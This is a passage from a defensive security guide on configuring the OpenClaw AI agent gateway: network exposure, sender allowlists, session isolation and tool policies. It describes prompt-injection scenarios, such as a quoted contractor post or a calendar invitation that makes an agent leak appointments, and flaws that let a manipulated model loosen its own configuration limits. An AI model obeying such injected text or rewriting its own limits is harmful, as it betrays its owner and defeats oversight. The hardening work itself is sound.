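Other counts vary widely. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), from the security firm Hunt.io, found over 17,500 exposed instances on 3 February. Penligent, a security vendor, cites later press reports of more than 135,000 and then more than 220,000 on SecurityScorecard's live dashboard. The highest figure, 605,904, comes from fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, published on a page that also promotes a hosting product. These counts come from different methods, so they don't give a reliable growth rate, but they suggest that exposure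 kept rising after the February warnings.

Some of this exposure may come from setup guides. A quick start from the hosting company E2B binds the gateway beyond loopback and turns off device authentication. If the user hasn't set a token, it falls back on "my-gateway-token", which anyone can read in the guide. By October 2026, OpenClaw rejected published example tokens and ignored the setting that turned off device authentication.

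### What each remedy stops

Loopback binding stops direct connections from other machines, including scanners that search the internet for open dashboards, but not connections from a web page open in a browser on the host or from another program running there.

Attackers can't guess a long random token. OpenClaw suggests generating one from 32 random bytes, and its audit command warns about any token or password shorter than 24 characters. The gateway now also slows repeated wrong guesses from the local machine and limits failed logins from each website separately, so a hostile page can't lock out the owner's command line. The documentation warns that someone who can open many local connections at once can still make guesses quickly. A strong token is especially important because OpenClaw still approves direct local pairing requests automatically.

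An Origin check stops other sites' pages from connecting to the gateway through the owner's browser. It would have blocked ClawJacked and kept a token stolen through CVE-2026-25253 from working against a loopback gateway. Operators who serve the dashboard beyond loopback should list its exact web address, because a wildcard accepts every site. OpenClaw also has a fallback that it labels dangerous, which relies on the Host header, the field that names the site the browser is requesting. An attacker who controls a domain can point its name at a private address, which is called DNS rebinding, and both headers will then name the attacker's domain. Programs other than browsers can put any value in the Origin header, so the check doesn't replace a login.

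Updating was the main remedy for CVE-2026-25253, since neither binding the gateway to loopback nor using a strong token stopped the attack. An owner whose gateway ran an affected version should also replace the token, because an attacker who already has it can keep using it after the update.

### Reaching the gateway from elsewhere

Many owners want to open the dashboard from another computer, and the easy way is to bind the gateway to an address other machines can reach. OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* (as of July 2026) lists five arrangements and recommends the narrowest one that meets the owner's needs.

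| Arrangement | Who can reach the gateway | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| SSH tunnel, gateway on loopback | People who can log in to the host over SSH | Careful control of SSH keys |
| Tailscale Serve, gateway on loopback | Devices on the owner's private Tailscale network | Control of that network and a trusted host |
| Binding to a private network | Devices the firewall lets through | A token or password, and no port forwarded from the internet |
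| Proxy with a company login | People who pass the login | The proxy being the only route in |
| Public internet | Anyone can try the proxy | A login proxy, encryption, rate limits, strict allowlists and sandboxing |

An SSH tunnel suits one person who already administers the host, since it adds no new public port. Tailscale, which links a person's devices into a private network, is easier to use from a phone. Its Serve feature keeps the gateway on loopback and forwards connections from the owner's other devices. Funnel, a similar feature that is easy to confuse with Serve, exposes the gateway to the public internet.

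Tailscale Serve can also let users log in to the dashboard without a token. OpenClaw looks up the connecting user through the Tailscale software on the host and checks that the result matches the name in the request. This applies to the dashboard and its WebSocket connection, while the HTTP interfaces still follow the gateway's ordinary login rules. Logging in this way relies on no hostile program running on the host. An owner who can't be sure of that should turn the feature off and require a token.

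OpenClaw has become stricter about which connections count as local. An early-2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Network* said the gateway could automatically approve pairing from the host's own Tailscale address. By October 2026, the gateway treated connections to that address as remote and required approval.

Binding the gateway to a home or office network lets more devices try to connect, including some that may be old or badly maintained. The traffic should be encrypted, because over plain HTTP anyone on the network path can read the shared token. On Macs, the gateway announces itself to the local network by default so that apps can find it. Most owners have no reason to broadcast the installation path and SSH port, which the standard announcement omits and the fuller one includes.

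When a proxy runs on the gateway's own host, every visitor's connection arrives from 127.0.0.1, so a gateway that checked only that address would treat strangers as local users. OpenClaw therefore checks for the headers that proxies add. With token or password login, it rejects requests that carry them on protected routes unless the operator has listed the proxy as trusted. The proxy must replace any forwarding address the visitor supplied, because if it only adds to the list of addresses, a visitor can include a false one.

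After any change, the owner should test that a permitted device can connect and that an unknown one can't. If the gateway may have been exposed too widely, OpenClaw advises returning it to loopback, closing any public route, blocking direct messages and refusing shell commands while the owner investigates. The owner should then replace the gateway's token and the credentials for any affected services, and check the logs and recent configuration changes before reopening access.

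## Who should be able to message the agent?

An outsider who can't reach the control interface can still message the agent, because a phone number or a bot's username is easy to find. Everyone the gateway accepts shares the agent's tools, so the owner should accept messages only from people she would trust with those tools, usually a much smaller group than her contacts.

OpenClaw has separate rules for direct messages and for group chats.

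### Direct messages

As of September 2026, OpenClaw had four policies for direct messages, which an operator sets for each channel:

| Policy | What the gateway does |
|---|---|
| pairing (default) | Sends an unknown sender a code and ignores them until an operator approves it |
| allowlist | Blocks unknown senders without offering a code |
| open | Accepts anyone, provided the allowlist contains the wildcard "*" |
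| disabled | Ignores all direct messages |

OpenClaw's *Pairing* (as of November 2026) describes an eight-character pairing code that expires after one hour. The code only lets the owner match a request to a person, for example when a friend reads it out over the phone. If she approves a code because an unknown account claims to be her brother, she hasn't verified who sent the request.

At most three pairing requests can wait on a channel, and the gateway ignores further ones until one expires or an operator approves one. This limits how many requests the owner has to handle, but requests from three strangers can block a friend's for up to an hour. If a channel has several accounts, each now has its own limit of three. Before version 2026.3.31 they shared one limit, according to Vulners' *Pairing pending-request caps were enforced per channel instead of per account*, so requests to one account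 could block new requests to another.

If the gateway has no command owner yet, approving a sender's code from the command line also makes that sender the command owner. A command owner can restart the gateway, change its configuration and approve shell commands from a chat. The browser dashboard has a separate checkbox for granting this role, and later approvals only allow direct messages. The owner should therefore pair her own account before anyone else's.

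Pairing is convenient while people are joining. Once the list is settled, the allowlist policy is safer because there are no more codes to approve by mistake. Before switching, the owner should check that the configuration lists everyone she wants to keep.

An empty allowlist should admit nobody, but two optional channel plugins failed to enforce this in early 2026. GitLab's *OpenClaw's Synology Chat dmPolicy=allowlist failed open on empty allowedUserIds* (2026) reports that versions 2026.2.22 and 2026.2.23 let unauthorised senders reach the agent when the list was empty. GitLab's *BlueBubbles (optional plugin) pairing/allowlist mismatch when allowFrom is empty* (2026) describes a similar flaw in the iMessage plugin BlueBubbles that also affected the pairing policy. An owner could easily have missed either flaw because the agent still answered her own messages.

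### Group chats

On WhatsApp the agent uses the owner's own account unless she gives it a separate number, so it can see every group she belongs to. OpenClaw's *Groups* (as of October 2026) sets out the checks on a group message in this order:

1. **Group policy.** "Disabled" drops every group message, and "open" skips the allowlists. The default, "allowlist", goes on to the next check.
2. **Group allowlist.** The gateway drops messages from groups that aren't on the list. If the list is empty, it drops them all.
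3. **Sender allowlist.** Within an accepted group, only the people on this list can start a turn.
4. **Mention.** By default the message must also mention the agent. If it doesn't, the agent stays quiet, but the gateway keeps the message as context for a later turn.

On many channels, a reply to the agent counts as a mention. A stranger can't use a reply to get past the sender check, because that check comes first. On Slack and Mattermost, every message in a thread the agent has joined also counts as a mention, unless an operator turns this off. On Discord, Telegram and WhatsApp, replying to the agent or quoting it always counts.

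OpenClaw advises operators to choose a message policy based on who is in the room. It considers the open policy normal for a private room of colleagues, family or friends, and recommends keeping "sender allowlists or mention gating" where strangers can join or post. A mention requirement alone gives little protection against strangers, since any of them can type the agent's name. It mainly stops the agent from answering unrelated conversations. Even in a private room, the open policy lets anyone who can add members decide who can message the agent, and that person may not be the gateway's owner.

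An owner who uses several channels can write one named list of people and refer to it from each channel's allowlist. OpenClaw's *Access groups* (as of October 2026) describes these lists as aliases that grant nothing by themselves. A misspelt reference admits nobody. On Discord, a list can also consist of everyone who can currently view a given Discord channel. That saves work for a team that already maintains one, but whoever manages that channel's permissions then also decides who can message the agent.

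### When approval for direct messages reaches a group

If the owner approves a friend for direct messages, that friend's messages still shouldn't start a turn in a group where only the owner may use the agent.

In OpenClaw version 2026.2.25, people approved only for direct messages could also message the agent in iMessage groups connected through BlueBubbles. This happened when the direct-message policy was pairing and the group policy was allowlist. The code added everyone an operator had approved through pairing to the group allowlist before checking whether a sender was allowed. GCVE's *OpenClaw has a BlueBubbles group allowlist mismatch via DM pairing-store fallback* (2026) reproduces the project's advisory, GHSA-25pw-4h6w-qwvm.

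The same mistake had occurred in OpenClaw before. GitLab's *OpenClaw iMessage group allowlist authorization inherited DM pairing-store identities* (2026), published on 18 February, describes it in the ordinary iMessage channel. OSV (2026) records it in Signal, and GitLab's *LINE group allowlist scope mismatch with DM pairing-store entries* (2026) in the messaging service LINE. The mistake recurred because individual channels built the combined list in their own code, so fixing one did not fix the others. In version 2026.2.26, the maintainers moved the decision into shared code and added an automatic check to stop later changes from mixing the lists again.

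VulnCheck's *Authorization Bypass via DM Pairing-Store Fallback in Group Allowlist* gives the BlueBubbles case a severity score of 2.3 out of 10, while VulnCheck's *Improper Authorization via DM Pairing Store Identity Inheritance in Group Allowlist* gives the general mistake 7.1. The higher score is based on assuming a serious loss of private information, and the lower one on assuming only slight interference with data. The lower score seems more accurate for most households, because the friend could already message the agent privately and, according to the advisory, gained no new power over the host. The flaw mattered more to an operator who let many people send direct messages but restricted a particular group to a few.

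The direct-message and group lists still overlap in one case, by design. On WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal, iMessage and Microsoft Teams, if the operator hasn't written a sender allowlist for groups, the gateway uses the direct-message allowlist from the configuration. This fallback no longer includes people approved through pairing. An owner who wants to allow different people in groups and direct messages has to write both lists.

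### Who starts the turn, and whose text the model reads

All these checks decide who can start a turn, but not whose words the model then reads.

Suppose the owner has her agent in a Microsoft Teams channel and is the only person on its sender allowlist. A contractor posts in a thread that a supplier has changed its bank details. He attaches an invoice and links to a page that explains the change. The owner quotes his post in a reply, mentions the agent and asks it to check whether he is right.

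Her message passes every check because she sent it. The gateway then adds the quoted post and the earlier messages in the thread, so the contractor's text reaches the model even though he can't start a turn himself. OpenClaw's contextVisibility setting controls this step:

| contextVisibility | The contractor's quoted post | His other messages in the thread |
|---|---|---|
| all (default) | The model reads it | The model reads them |
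| allowlist | The gateway removes it | The gateway removes them |
| allowlist_quote | The model reads it | The gateway removes them |

The strictest setting makes the agent nearly useless here, because it receives the question without the post the question is about. The third setting is a reasonable compromise, because it includes the one message the owner chose and removes older ones that she may never have read. But the message she chose could contain an injected instruction, so the setting reduces the amount of untrusted text without making what remains safe.

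The filter works only on context that the messaging channel supplies, so none of the three settings covers the invoice, the linked page or anything else a tool returns. It also wouldn't catch the contractor's words if the owner pasted them into her own message.

In May 2026, OpenClaw still described the filter as planned and warned that some channels passed quoted text through regardless. By October it worked on eleven channels, including Teams, Slack, WhatsApp and Telegram. OpenClaw's maintainers don't count it as a security flaw when the model only sees text from someone outside the allowlist, and they ask for evidence that the text crossed a trust boundary. This fits their view that limits on tools matter more than filtering, but an owner could easily assume that the allowlist controls what the model sees.

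### Giving each requester different tools

An operator can let everyone in a group talk to the agent without giving them all the same tools. OpenClaw's toolsBySender setting adds or removes tools depending on who is asking. In a Telegram group, for example, the operator might deny the shell to everyone and restore it for one colleague.

The most specific rule applies. The gateway looks first for a rule about that sender in that group, then for a rule about the group, and then for the default rules, again starting with the sender. A requester can't escape tool restrictions by asking the agent to start a helper, because the helper inherits them. Even an empty sender rule for a particular agent replaces the matching global rule, so it can remove restrictions that the operator meant to keep.

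Each rule must also identify the sender. OpenClaw's *Configuration — tool policy* (as of October 2026) allows account IDs, phone numbers, usernames and display names, but recommends account IDs for any rule that grants extra tools. People can change usernames and display names, so a rule that matches a name grants its tools to whoever currently uses that name.

OpenClaw's own code has contained this mistake several times. OSV's *OpenClaw's typed sender-key matching for toolsBySender prevents identity-collision policy bypass* (2026) reports that before version 2026.2.22, a rule that didn't specify the type of identifier could match a display name, so someone who took a privileged colleague's name could receive that colleague's tools. The fix added explicit types and made the older rules match only IDs.

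The allowlists had a similar problem because they could match display names, which users can change. OSV's *Privilege Escalation via Mutable Discord Display Names in allowFrom* (2026) rates the Discord flaw 8.6 out of 10, probably because it could give an outsider access to the agent. OSV describes the same flaw in the Slack allowlist. OpenClaw fixed the Discord flaw in version 2026.5.7 and the Slack one in 2026.5.3. Telegram sender allowlists accept only numeric IDs, which the setup program looks up from usernames. Even a stable ID identifies the account rather than the person using it, so anyone who picks up a colleague's unlocked phone can use the agent with that colleague's tools.

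In the Teams example, the gateway would have ignored the contractor if he had mentioned the agent himself. But the owner quotes him in her own request, so the model reads his words with her tools available, possibly including owner-only tools. A rule about the contractor doesn't prevent this, because the gateway chooses tools based on who made the request and doesn't check who wrote the rest of the prompt.

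OpenClaw's *Hardened baselines* therefore treats per-sender rules as an extra layer of defence and doesn't rely on them to separate hostile users. In a room where outsiders post, it is safer to restrict the tools for everyone, including the owner, who can ask for anything riskier in a direct message. She shouldn't add an exception for herself in that room, because the sender rule would override the restriction.

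### Separate sessions for direct messages

People can also see each other's information without any injected instruction. Suppose that one morning the owner asks her agent about an employee's sick leave. That afternoon, another employee, whom she approved so he could ask about holiday dates, asks the agent what it has been working on. Nothing blocks his question, because he is an approved sender and the question is ordinary. Under OpenClaw's default, both conversations are in the same session, so the model may answer him from the morning's messages.

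The dmScope setting controls how the gateway divides direct messages into sessions:

| dmScope | Which messages share a session |
|---|---|
| main (default) | All direct messages from everyone |
| per-peer | One sender's messages, even from different channels |
| per-channel-peer | One sender's messages on one channel |
| per-account-channel-peer | One sender's messages to one of the gateway's accounts on one channel |

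OpenClaw recommends the per-channel-peer setting when more than one person can message the agent, and its audit command suggests isolation when it detects several people sending direct messages. If one person writes from both Telegram and Signal, the operator can link the two identities so they share a session. As of July 2026, sessions restarted each day at 4 a.m. by default. That usually limits how much history people share, but it would not have separated the sick leave from the holiday question, because both came up on the same day.

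Approving a second person doesn't change the default session setting. The owner has to remember to change it while she is thinking about a pairing code, so the best time to set per-channel-peer is before the second approval.

Separate sessions keep conversations apart, but the agent still uses one workspace and one memory for all of them, so something it saves during the owner's conversation may come up in someone else's. If the operator allows it, session tools also let the agent read other people's conversations.

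The session a message joins can also affect where commands run. OpenClaw documents a setup in which group chats run in a sandbox while the main session, which includes the owner's direct messages, runs on the host. The gateway chooses where to run commands by session rather than by person. Under the default dmScope, a friend's direct messages also join the main session, so a shell command the friend requests would run on the host. In this setup, approving someone for direct messages can give them considerably more power than letting them into a group.

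### Commands typed into a chat

OpenClaw treats some messages, which begin with a slash, as commands instead of passing them to the model as ordinary requests. For example, /new starts a new session. Some of these commands change the gateway itself, so an operator has to decide who may use them.

OpenClaw's *Configuration — chat commands* describes commands.allowFrom, a list of who may use commands. If the operator sets this list, the gateway uses only it to decide who may use commands. Otherwise, anyone on the channel's allowlist or approved through pairing may use them. OpenClaw warns that a wildcard in a channel's allowlist effectively opens commands to everyone there. An operator should therefore write a separate command list before opening an agent to the public.

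The second list, commands.ownerAllowFrom, names the people who may use owner-only commands. They still need separate permission to message the agent, and an ordinary entry in a channel's allowlist doesn't make someone an owner. Commands that run a shell, edit the configuration, manage plugins or change MCP servers are off by default, but the restart command is on.

Before version 2026.4.21, a wildcard that let anyone message the agent could also let any sender pass the owner check for commands such as /config and /debug. GitLab's *Owner-enforced commands could accept wildcard channel senders as command owners* (2026) reports that this happened on certain channels, and only if the operator hadn't explicitly named an owner. GitLab rates the flaw 4.3 out of 10, partly because it didn't give senders owner-only tools or admin rights on the control interface.

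## Which tools should the agent be given?

Once a message has passed the sender checks, the agent's tools determine how much harm the message can do. Removing the shell is more reliable than instructing the model not to use it. According to OpenClaw's *Overview* (as of October 2026), the gateway applies its tool rules before calling the model, and the model doesn't receive descriptions of the tools those rules remove.

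### How OpenClaw builds the list

OpenClaw starts from a profile, a ready-made set of tools. In October 2026 OpenClaw documented four:

| Profile | Main contents |
|---|---|
| minimal | Session status, and gateway maintenance such as updates and restarts |
| messaging | Sending messages, reading and managing sessions, starting helper agents, gateway maintenance, configured MCP servers |
| coding | Shell, files, web search, sessions, memory, scheduled jobs, media generation, gateway maintenance, configured MCP servers |
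| full | Every core tool, plus optional tools from enabled plugins |

If the operator sets no profile, the agent gets every core tool but not the optional plugin tools. In September, OpenClaw's local setup program used the coding profile by default for new installations, so an owner who accepted the default began with an agent that could run commands and edit files.

The profile is only the first layer. OpenClaw's *Multi-agent sandbox and tools* (as of November 2026) gives the full order:

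1. The profile, either the agent's own or the global one.
2. A profile for the model's provider, such as Anthropic or OpenAI.
3. The global allow and deny lists.
4. The allow and deny lists for that provider.
5. The agent's own allow and deny lists.
6. The agent's lists for that provider.
7. The sandbox's list, if the session runs in a sandbox.
8. The list for subagents, which are helpers that another agent has started.

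An agent can use a tool only if every layer allows it. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* adds two rules: a deny entry always wins, and a non-empty allow list blocks every tool it doesn't name. If the operator denies the shell globally, adding it to one agent's allow list doesn't restore it. The provider layers let an owner who sometimes switches to a cheaper model give that model fewer tools.

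The operator adds a tool to a profile with alsoAllow, a setting separate from the allow list. The two are easy to confuse, and one of OpenClaw's own examples seems to confuse them. It gives a support agent the messaging profile and an allow list containing only Slack, and OpenClaw describes the result as the messaging tools plus Slack. Under the stated rules, that allow list would block the other messaging tools. OpenClaw recommends typing /tools in the relevant session to check which tools the agent actually has, and an owner can do this.

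A mistake in an allow list can leave the agent with no tools, for example if the list names only a tool whose plugin is missing. OpenClaw then stops before sending anything to the model. The owner sees the failure and can correct the list, whereas an agent that carried on without tools might give her plausible answers for days.

The sandbox layer often confuses people who use MCP servers. The messaging and coding profiles allow the tools of every MCP server the operator has configured, but in a sandboxed session the sandbox's own list must also include them. Otherwise, the server starts normally but its tools never reach the model. Adding group:plugins to the list is the quickest fix, but it allows every tool from every loaded plugin and MCP server. Naming the one tool the agent needs takes a minute longer and allows only that tool.

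### A limit for the whole deployment

These layers are all part of the ordinary configuration, where profiles, groups and wildcards can add tools that nobody has considered individually. By October 2026, OpenClaw also had a stricter setting, gatewayPolicy, for whoever deploys the gateway. It contains a list of individual tools and rejects wildcards, groups and entries that cover a whole plugin. An empty list permits no tools. The gateway applies this setting after the other grants, and it also limits the tools available in the owner's conversations.

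Many tools combine several actions, so gatewayPolicy also requires a list of permitted actions for each tool with an action field. OpenClaw's example permits only the sessions tool's patch action, which changes a session's settings. The tool description given to the model lists only that action, and the gateway checks the action again just before running it. This check comes after any hooks (code that can alter a request), so a hook can't get a forbidden action to run by changing a permitted request.

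Changing the policy requires a gateway restart. The policy limits only the model's requests, so people using the control interface keep their usual rights. OpenClaw can also run Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a backend, and the policy doesn't cover Codex's built-in tools or arbitrary programs that such a backend starts locally. For a single owner with one agent, an ordinary allow list is probably enough. The stricter policy makes more sense for a firm that runs gateways for its staff and wants a limit that ordinary configuration changes can't loosen.

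### The hardened baseline, worked through

OpenClaw publishes a configuration called the hardened baseline, which owners can copy and loosen for agents they trust. As of September 2026, the baseline used the messaging profile and denied the tool groups group:automation (gateway control and scheduling), group:runtime (running commands) and group:fs (files). It also denied two individual tools, sessions_spawn, which starts a helper agent, and sessions_send, which runs another session on the same gateway.

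Applying those denials to the messaging profile, as OpenClaw listed it in October, gives this result:

| In the messaging profile | After the baseline's denials |
|---|---|
| gateway | Gone, through group:automation |
| sessions_spawn, sessions_send | Gone, by name |
| message | Still there |
| conversations_list, conversations_send, conversations_turn | Still there |
| sessions, sessions_list, sessions_history, sessions_search, session_status | Still there |
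| subagents, sessions_yield | Still there |
| ask_user, theme | Still there |
| Tools from configured MCP servers | Still there |

Only three tools disappear, which leaves thirteen built-in ones plus any that the MCP servers offer. A gateway with several users also keeps personal_instructions, which lets the agent read and update the requester's own preferences file. Denying group:runtime and group:fs removes nothing here, because the messaging profile contains no shell or file tools. Those two entries matter if somebody later switches the agent to a wider profile.

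The baseline and the profile table are about six weeks apart. This gap doesn't affect the result for MCP servers, because OpenClaw's September documentation already included them in the messaging profile. Its description of the session tools also puts the conversation tools in that profile.

Of the remaining tools, conversations_send writes to a chosen outside conversation, and conversations_turn does the same and waits for the reply, according to OpenClaw. The message tool can also send to other conversations, and as of November 2026 OpenClaw let it send messages from one service to another by default. A manipulated agent on the hardened baseline may therefore be able to forward a private message to somebody else, even though it can't run a shell command.

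MCP servers are the larger gap, because what they can do varies from server to server. If the owner has connected one that edits files, the agent can edit files through it, since group:fs covers only OpenClaw's own four file tools. The sandbox's second check doesn't prevent this either, because the baseline doesn't turn the sandbox on.

The agent can also still read old conversations. The baseline gives each person's direct messages a separate session, but it sets session visibility to "agent", which covers all of that agent's sessions. When two people message the same agent, a turn started by one may therefore be able to read the other's conversation through sessions_history. OpenClaw documents a stricter value, "self", which limits the session tools to the current session.

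An owner who wants to keep the baseline can close most of these gaps with a few changes:

- Adding bundle-mcp to the deny list removes the tools of all configured MCP servers and keeps the profile's built-in tools, according to OpenClaw.
- Denying conversations_send and conversations_turn removes the tools that write to outside conversations.
- Setting both of the message tool's crossContext options to false confines its sending, editing and deleting to the current conversation. OpenClaw describes these options as limits on the message tool, so they may not cover the conversation tools.
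- Setting session visibility to "self" keeps each session's history out of the others.

For an agent that only talks to people, the baseline is still far better than the coding profile because it gives the agent no shell or file access. Its maintainers may have kept the sending tools on purpose, since an agent with a messaging profile presumably needs to send messages. But an owner who copies a "hardened" configuration could reasonably but wrongly assume that it stops her agent from writing to strangers.

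### Why a list of permitted tools ages better

The baseline's deny list hasn't changed for months. A copy of OpenClaw's repository from 21 February 2026 has the same five entries, and so does OpenClaw's July documentation. By September the maintainers had tightened other parts of the baseline, adding the session visibility setting and turning off messages between agents.

The tools changed much more. In an early-2026 copy of OpenClaw's tool reference, group:sessions contained five tools, and the baseline denied two of them individually. By October the group contained fourteen, including all three conversation tools, so the same unedited list now denies two of fourteen.

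Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults are meant to avoid this weakness of denylists. An allowlist written in February would have left out the conversation tools until somebody chose to add them.

Denying "write" is a small example of the same problem. OpenClaw's write tool saves files, but an agent denied it can still change files with apply_patch, which applies a set of edits. Allowing write, however, also enables apply_patch for models that support it. Denying group:fs removes both tools, along with the ones for reading and editing.

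Denying the tools that change files doesn't make the agent read-only if it keeps the shell, because shell commands can change files too. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* explains that tool rules filter by name and don't check what a command does. OpenClaw's audit command checks for cases where the operator has denied the file-changing tools but left an unconfined shell.

Renaming a tool can also defeat a denylist. OpenClaw renamed its tool for inspecting images from `image` to `view_image`, so an old entry denying `image` doesn't block the tool until the owner runs OpenClaw's repair command. One of OpenClaw's examples, for an agent open to the public, still denied the old name in late October. That example still blocks the tool because it also has an allowlist, which doesn't include `view_image`.

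Allowlists also have drawbacks. The owner has to find out what the agent needs, and an update that renames a tool can break a working agent. Allowlists also lose much of their advantage when they contain groups. When OpenClaw added a setup helper to group:automation and group:openclaw, every configuration that allowed either group began to allow the helper. Groups are useful in a deny list, because a new tool added to a denied group is denied from the start.

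### The guard on configuration writes

OpenClaw's maintainers ran into the same problem in their own code. In early 2026, the gateway tool could change the gateway's configuration, and a guard was supposed to stop the model from changing settings that only an operator should change. The guard used a list of protected settings that the maintainers updated by hand.

GitHub Advisory Database's *Agent gateway config mutations could change protected operator settings* (2026) reports that before version 2026.4.20, that list omitted several settings, including the sandbox rules, the list of enabled plugins, the gateway's login settings and the configuration of MCP servers. A manipulated model with access to the gateway tool could therefore have changed its own limits, so the maintainers added more settings to the list.

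The longer list lasted until version 2026.4.23, whose number is dated three days later. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026, GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr) explains that the configuration had grown to include settings that the list did not cover. These included settings for running commands, network proxies and forwarding credentials, and a change to any of them could survive a restart.

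This time the maintainers reversed the rule. The guard now let the model change a few settings for prompts, model choice and mentions, and rejected all other changes. The model couldn't change any setting added later until somebody allowed it.

The two flaws are very similar, but the first advisory rates its flaw as medium and the second rates its flaw as high. Exploiting either one required access to a tool reserved for the owner, which supports the lower rating. The second advisory justifies the higher rating on the grounds that the owner's right to use the tool doesn't make the model trustworthy, and that this guard was the barrier between the owner and the model. That reasoning seems right, since the owner's requests can lead the model to read text written by a stranger.

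The maintainers later removed the gateway tool's ability to change the configuration. On 8 September, according to OpenClaw, the tool could read the configuration and start an update that the owner had requested, but it couldn't restart the gateway as a separate action. By late October it could also restart the gateway and permanently delete old rollback copies. Each maintenance action needed an explicit request from the owner or a schedule set by an operator. In the minimal, messaging and coding profiles, the tool could no longer read the configuration unless the operator added it by name.

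### Tools that affect later turns

Most tools can do harm only during the turn in which the agent uses them. If a manipulated agent sends a foolish message, for example, the owner can read it, apologise and tighten the rules. Tools that change the configuration, schedule jobs or start other agents are worse, because their effects continue after the turn ends.

If an attacker manipulates the model into changing the gateway's configuration even once, that change can remove limits that would have stopped later attacks.

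A harmful scheduled job keeps running after the owner has closed the conversation, for example by forwarding each day's messages every night. OpenClaw's scheduled jobs can also run commands directly instead of starting an agent turn, so permission to schedule jobs may include permission to run commands. The gatewayPolicy setting can forbid the model from creating or running these command jobs while still allowing ordinary ones. It checks the stored job as well as the request, so the model can't get around the rule by editing an existing job and leaving its type out of the request.

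A request may run under different limits when an agent passes it to a new agent or an existing session. For example, a public agent without a shell may be able to have the owner's main agent run a command by sending it a task. OpenClaw therefore advises denying sessions_spawn unless the agent needs helpers, and restricting which agents it may start. By default, a helper inherits whatever sandbox setting applies, which may leave it unsandboxed. If the work must stay in a sandbox, the caller can require one, and the request fails if the helper would run without it.

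OpenClaw's list of tools to deny to agents that handle untrusted content consists of `gateway`, `cron`, `sessions_spawn` and `sessions_send`. The list now looks too short because it omits `openclaw`, a newer tool through which agents can request configuration changes. The tool turns each request into one of a fixed set of operations and applies the permissions of the run that made the request. A restricted run needs a person's approval, but a run with Full Access, which can be the default, can make permitted changes without an approval prompt.

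The three restricted profiles don't include the openclaw tool. But an agent with the full profile, or with no profile set, could keep it even after the owner follows the recommendation to deny four other tools. Ownership and permission checks still prevent a stranger from using it directly, but a page that the owner asks the agent to read might influence how the agent uses it.

Denying group:automation should remove the openclaw tool and the plugins tool, which installs plugins, but OpenClaw's own pages are inconsistent about this. The October list of that group includes both tools, while a list in the November documentation has only cron and gateway. Until the lists match, it is safer to deny openclaw and plugins by name as well.

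Another approach is to make such a tool unavailable regardless of the configuration. Hermes Agent, an agent program from Nous Research, has a tool for installing plugins and skills that works only in sessions from its desktop app. According to Nous Research's *Toolsets Reference*, the tool never appears in messaging sessions or scheduled jobs, even if the configuration names it. Owners can't use it to install plugins from their phones, but neither a careless setting nor a stranger's message can make it available in a chat.

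### Choosing a list from the task

It is tempting to start with everything and remove what looks dangerous. Starting from the task usually gives a much shorter list.

Suppose the owner of the small firm wants an assistant on Telegram that tells her what is in her calendar and books meetings when she asks. The assistant reaches her calendar through an MCP server called "calendar", whose tools can list, create, change, delete and share events. OpenClaw names MCP tools after their server, so the tool that lists events might be called calendar__list_events.

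| What the assistant has to do | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Tell her what is on Thursday | calendar__list_events |
| Book a meeting | calendar__create_event |
| Ask which of two times she prefers | Nothing extra, since it can ask in its reply |
| Send her the answer | Nothing extra, since the gateway delivers replies |
| Send a summary every morning | A scheduled job, which she can create herself |

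The assistant needs only two tools. It doesn't need a shell, files, web access, the message tool or any session tools. It also doesn't need to delete events. She can delete one herself in a few seconds, and a wrong deletion is hard to notice until somebody misses the meeting.

In OpenClaw, she could give this agent the messaging profile and an allow list with only those two names. The profile allows MCP tools, and the allow list then removes everything except the two tools. The stricter minimal profile wouldn't work because it excludes MCP tools, and a later allow list can't restore them. If the agent runs in a sandbox, she also has to name the two tools in the sandbox's list.

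Writing out the tool names is better than using `calendar__*`, which would admit every tool on that server. If the server's developer adds a tool next month that emails the whole calendar to a contact, the wildcard would admit it automatically.

She should then test the list by asking the assistant to delete an unimportant event. A refusal is weak evidence that the delete tool is gone, because the model may still have it and could use it another time. The /tools command shows whether the tool is available, and the gateway's log records which rule removed it.

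If she later wants the assistant to move meetings as well, she can add the tool for changing events then. She can also remove any tool she never uses.

### When a tool's name is too coarse

Even the two-tool assistant has more power than the owner may want. Creating an event often means inviting guests, and the calendar service emails them the invitation, including a description that can contain any text. Anyone who can send the owner an invitation can put text in her calendar, which the assistant will read when she asks about that day. An attacker could use an invitation to instruct the assistant to create a new event, copy the week's appointments into its description and invite an outside address.

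The gateway would let this request through because the tool's name was on the allowlist. The request is dangerous because of its recipient. With other tools, the danger may come from the path, as when a file tool meant for one folder opens the owner's tax records. With a payment tool, it may come from the amount, since the same tool might pay a £20 invoice or a £20,000 one.

OpenClaw can limit some of these details for its own tools. The crossContext options restrict where the message tool can send, and the workspaceOnly setting keeps the file tools inside the agent's folder. The gatewayPolicy setting can limit a tool to certain actions. Its filter checks only the action field, so it could permit a "create" action without controlling who receives the invitation.

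Some systems support rules about a request's contents. In Docker's agent configuration, a rule can combine a tool's name with a pattern for one of its arguments, such as the path of a file to write. The system checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then rules that ask a person. So if an owner allows all file writing and adds a rule to ask before the agent writes in an important folder, the system never asks, because the broader allow rule has already matched. The owner has to narrow the allow rule for the ask rule to take effect.

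Patterns work fairly well for paths, since every path inside a folder starts with that folder's name. They work less well for amounts, because a text pattern compares the characters in 900 and 1,000, not their values. They are also unreliable for shell commands, since a command that starts harmlessly can do something harmful later on.

The simplest solution for the calendar is a narrower tool. If the owner or her developer controls the MCP server, they can offer a version of create_event with no guest field, so the model cannot invite anyone, whatever text it has read. She would have to add guests herself, which is a minor inconvenience if most of her bookings are reminders. If most are meetings with clients, this would be a real nuisance, and the tool could instead accept only addresses from her existing contacts.

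She can also set limits in the service that the tool connects to. An account that can see only her work calendar prevents the agent from reading her medical appointments, and a prepaid card with £100 on it limits what a payment tool can spend. These limits hold even if the gateway's rules contain a mistake, because a different system enforces them.

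## Why keep browsers and plugins off until they are needed?

The calendar assistant never opens a web page, so its owner would gain nothing from a browser. Enabling one would still add the browser's own flaws, a store of logins and a new way for strangers' text to reach the model. Fail-safe defaults apply to whole features as well as to people and tools, so a feature that nobody uses should stay off.

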